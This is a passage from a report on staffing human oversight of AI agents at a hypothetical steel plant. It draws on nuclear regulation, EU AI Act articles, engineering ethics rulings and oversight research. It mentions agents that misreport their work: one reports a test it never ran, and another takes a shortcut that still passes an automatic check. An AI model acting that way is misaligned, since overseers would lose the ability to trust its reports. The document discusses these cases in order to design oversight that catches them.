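Much of ONR's advice also applies to AI. The plant remains responsible for what the agent does. It can supervise the agent more closely where the risk is higher, which ONR calls a graded approach. It should also have a plan in case the vendor goes out of business or withdraws the model.

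The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a contractor's staff to be as well qualified as the company's own would be in the same role. This is harder to check for an AI agent, because its record in one field is weak evidence of its ability in another.

An agent can also change suddenly, because its vendor can replace the underlying model in one update. ONR lets a company supervise a contractor less if the contractor's past performance and quality controls justify it. That makes sense because an experienced firm usually changes little from month to month. If a plant relaxes its supervision of an agent on the same grounds, an update can leave it relying on the record of a system it no longer uses. The plant should supervise the agent more closely again after each update until the new model has built up its own record.

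Unlike an AI agent, contractors on a nuclear site have something to lose, because they share legal accountability for safety. If an agent fails, the plant bears the whole loss unless the contract makes the vendor pay.

An agent is easier to supervise than a contractor in one respect. It can repeat an analysis with different assumptions twenty times in a morning, whereas a contractor may charge thousands of dollars to repeat it once. The metallurgist can therefore challenge the agent's work much more thoroughly, as long as she knows which assumptions to vary.

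ONR's guidance is about people and doesn't discuss whether an AI could be part of the core capability. Its treatment of responsible designers suggests that an AI couldn't. The company needs the core capability to control whoever does the work, so it can't consist of the system that does the work.

### Do experts make better managers?

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership at Bayes Business School, argues that experts should lead organisations of experts. In a 2011 study of highly ranked American hospitals, she found that quality scores were about 25% higher where the chief executive was a doctor.

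This comparison can't establish that doctors run hospitals better, because the best hospitals may find it easier to attract eminent doctors as leaders. Goodall acknowledged that her data couldn't rule out this reverse causation.

Two of her other studies handle the problem better because they follow organisations over time. Among 55 research universities, those led by more highly cited scholars later improved more in research. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she studied about 15,000 professional basketball games and found that teams won more under coaches who had been outstanding players. The improvement appeared within a year of a new coach's arrival. Still, a university that decides to prioritise research might both hire a distinguished scholar and spend more on laboratories, and the spending could explain some of its improvement.

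It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to supervising AI. One of Goodall's explanations is that experts have credibility with the people they lead, but an AI agent doesn't need its supervisor to be credible. Another is that experts set better standards and evaluate work better. That advantage should carry over, but her studies don't show how much of the overall effect it explains.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from government purchasing, which is also closer to supervising an agent. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) combined records of US federal contracts for services and construction with measures of each office's competence, based largely on a survey of federal employees. Simply comparing offices would have been misleading, because an office with easy contracts has few delays and may look competent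 as a result.

The researchers got around this by using the deaths of certain employees, which can reduce an office's competence but presumably have nothing to do with how its contracts were going. They estimated how much these deaths changed competence, and then how delays and costs varied with those changes. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations.

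In an earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018) estimated that if every office had been as competent as NASA's, which ranked in about the top tenth, delays would have fallen by 7.2 million days and price renegotiations by $13.5 billion between 2010 and 2015.

The method assumes that a death affects contracts only by lowering competence. But a death also leaves a vacant post and grieving colleagues, which could delay a contract in any office, so the true effect of competence may be smaller than the estimate. The study also concerns the competence of an office rather than of one manager, and cooperation among colleagues seemed to explain much of the benefit. The study supports having capable people on the buyer's side, but it doesn't show whether the plant's operations manager should study metallurgy or work more closely with someone who has.

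### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has three articles about the people who oversee AI. Article 4 applies to nearly every company that develops or uses AI. Articles 14 and 26 cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and in July 2026 the EU postponed both articles. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from an independent information site, gives the new dates.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | When |
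|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and users of AI | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk AI | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |
| 26 | Companies that use high-risk AI | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Same dates as Article 14 |

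*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the abilities Article 14 requires of an overseer: understanding what the system can and can't do, staying alert to automation bias, interpreting the output correctly, and overriding or stopping the system. Interpreting the output requires domain expertise, since nobody can interpret a tempering cycle correctly without knowing what it does to steel.

Article 4 is about AI literacy, not that kind of knowledge, and the operations manager, who uses AI tools every day, is probably literate enough already. Until July the article required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change and gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason.

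The high-risk rules may not cover the plant's most dangerous decisions. Under the regulation, an AI system has a safety function if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only to optimise performance, automate work or check quality for non-safety reasons doesn't qualify. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, such a system can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules might therefore cover an agent that controls a furnace full of explosive gas. But an agent that designs a housing isn't a component of it, so the rules probably don't cover the agent's choice of a thinner wall, even though a burst housing could kill someone.

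Other safety laws still apply to the product. But the plant can't use the AI Act as a list of the experts it needs.

### What American engineers must do before they sign

In the United States, a licensed engineer who puts her seal on a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active involvement from conception to completion. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings doesn't meet the definition.

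NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the rule to a hypothetical case. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had always relied on a mentor to check reports, but the mentor had retired. Engineer A used one AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and another, unfamiliar one to draw up changes to the site's groundwater equipment. Engineer A checked the report carefully against professional journals but only skimmed the plans. The client then found that some dimensions in the plans didn't line up and that safety features required by local rules were missing.

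NSPE's ethics board did not object to the use of AI itself. It accepted how Engineer A had checked the report, but criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's confidential data and omitting technical citations. It ruled that sealing the plans was unethical because Engineer A had not been in responsible charge of them. The board compared AI to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for it, challenge its recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

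Engineer A was an expert and still missed faults that the client could see. A good metallurgist could easily miss faults too if the plant that appoints her gives her only ten minutes for each furnace cycle.

Two older rulings are relevant to other problems with agents. In one, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, and began offering design services he had no experience in. The board found this unethical. In NSPE Case 86-02, a chief engineer sealed his staff's plans even though the firm had too many projects for him to review each one in detail. The board ruled against him too. A supervisor who can run twenty agents at once may be in the same position, because it is much easier to keep that many agents busy than to understand all their designs.

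State licensing rules can be just as strict as NSPE's rulings, which are ethical opinions. *Ethics Program 2026* (2026), a training course from North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT), explains that an engineer in that state must have "full professional knowledge of and control over" the work. If part of a project falls outside the engineer's field, a qualified engineer from the other field must do that part.

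Many states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing, so the pump-housing plant might not need a licensed engineer. Responsible charge is still a useful standard for it. Under that standard, the plant couldn't let the agent work alone for a week and then ask the design engineer to sign. She would have to set the limits beforehand and take part in the main decisions, such as the minimum wall thickness, while the agent can still change them easily.

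### Experts in the work and experts in AI failures

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of overseer: domain experts, who know the work well enough to judge the AI's output, and oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures in any subject.

An example in *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) shows why a plant may want both. A biology laboratory asked an agent whether fruit flies moved differently when a light was on. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass the automatic check. The researchers found the problem only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer, and they recognised it because they knew why biologists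 measure every fly.

Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The researchers worried that an agent moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, could shift every label by one video frame. The graph would still look plausible. Someone who knows how programs go wrong would think of this error without knowing any biology.

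At the pump-housing plant, the two kinds of overseer would probably notice different things:

| Problem | Metallurgist | Specialist in AI failures |
|---|---|---|
| Slow cooling makes this alloy brittle | Likely to notice | Unlikely to notice |
| The agent uses a handbook value where it should use the plant's own measurement | Likely to notice if she reads that page | Likely to ask where the number came from |
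| The agent reports a test that it never ran | Might notice if the result looks odd | Likely to compare the report with the log |
| Errors become more common after a model update | Unlikely to notice from single cases | Likely to notice from monthly figures |

No study seems to have directly compared the two kinds. Faas and colleagues studied only domain experts, twelve people in psychology and computer science who checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the AI was weak and checking those areas. So domain experts seem to need some of the other kind of knowledge to use their time well.

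*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the job of supervision. In its example, an AI looks for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy. The proposal came from a research seminar and hasn't been tested, but it fits the laboratory's experience.

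If the plant can afford only one of them, it should choose the metallurgist over the specialist in AI failures. She can learn in a few weeks the common ways agents fail, especially if somebody shows her the plant's past cases. The specialist would need years to learn metallurgy.

### Does naming an overseer only shift the blame?

Some researchers think that requiring a human overseer can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they show that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it.

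Passi and Singh make a similar argument about agents. They use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. They argue that an overseer needs to know the system, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. Companies often provide only the last of these, as a pause button.

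Even a complete record may not give a supervisor a usable view of the agents' work. In one test, five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading the messages would take about half an hour, though someone could answer the question with a list and a map.

At the plant, for example, the managing director could name the operations manager as overseer of all the agent's work, and she could sign the change to slow cooling. If a housing cracked eight years later, the company would have her signature, but appointing her would not have made the plant any safer.

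Defenders of the EU's rules reply that the law doesn't accept this kind of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older data-protection rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to satisfy the older rule by having a person rubber-stamp the computer's decisions, but that wouldn't satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people can do some of the oversight before an agent acts. If reacting to mistakes isn't effective on its own, Article 14 would also oblige developers to build in ways to oversee the agent's work in advance.

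These replies are right about what the law requires but don't explain how anyone would enforce it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that an outsider can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but that doesn't show that the person would catch a mistake.

Gaube and colleagues share much of the critics' concern, but they insist that oversight doesn't happen by itself and that somebody has to be given the job. They seem right, because if the plant responded to Green by naming nobody, the slow-cooling proposal would go through without even a signature. A better response is to require the evidence Green asks for, which a plant is well placed to collect.

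### Testing a candidate

Before the plant appoints someone to oversee a particular kind of decision, it can test her on the agent's old proposals, some of which have known faults. The test must include plenty of sound proposals, because someone who rejects everything would find every fault. An expert from outside the plant may have to prepare it.

The test has to be fairly long to measure a candidate's detection rate precisely. If she finds 8 of 10 faults, her measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. If she finds 32 of 40, the interval narrows to about 64–91%. Her own confidence can't replace the test, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that confidence was a poor indicator of who had missed a silent defect.

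The plant should also check that the metallurgist has the power to act. Passi and Singh advise companies to specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, make it redo the work, or challenge a result before anyone uses it. If she can't hold back a shipment at nine in the evening without asking the operations manager, her role is only advisory.

### Staffing the pump-housing plant

Most decisions about steel can wait for an expert to arrive, so the plant doesn't need the equivalent of a nuclear plant's technical advisor on every shift.

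| Decision | Expertise needed | Held by | Present or on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of furnace loads, and which customer waits | Production planning | Operations manager | Present by day; the agent follows her rules at night |
| Stopping the agent and making the furnace safe | The emergency steps | Furnace technician, though anyone may press the button | Present on every shift |
| New or changed heat treatment | Metallurgy of the plant's alloys | Metallurgist | On call; the first load waits for her approval |
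| Whether to ship a load after a furnace fault | Metallurgy of the plant's alloys | Metallurgist or her deputy | On call; the load waits in the warehouse |
| Wall thickness, flanges and required number of starts | Stress and fatigue | Design engineer, who reports to the managing director | Present in working hours |
| Steel for seawater pumps | Corrosion | Outside specialist under contract | By appointment |
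| How many castings to X-ray | Casting flaws and sampling | Quality engineer, independent of production | Present in working hours |
| The agent's permissions, model updates and tests with planted faults | How AI agents fail | Specialist, perhaps shared with other plants | Regular visits, and on call after an update |
| Giving the agent a new kind of decision | Whichever of these fields it touches | Managing director, advised by those experts | At a scheduled meeting |

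The metallurgist needs about one working day a week to handle two new furnace cycles at four hours each, so a small plant could share her with other companies. But ONR warns against depending on a single expert, so the plant should also name a deputy. If the metallurgist answers her phone on 90% of nights and the deputy on 80%, neither will answer on about 2% of nights, or seven nights a year. On those nights the technician holds the load until morning.

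One person can hold several roles if she has the expertise for each. The operations manager shouldn't hold the design or inspection role, however much she learns, because decisions in both affect how fast she can ship.

If the plant can't find anyone for a row, it should not let the agent make that decision. It can keep using the old alloy, wall and furnace cycle, which have been in service for years, until it finds somebody who can judge a change.
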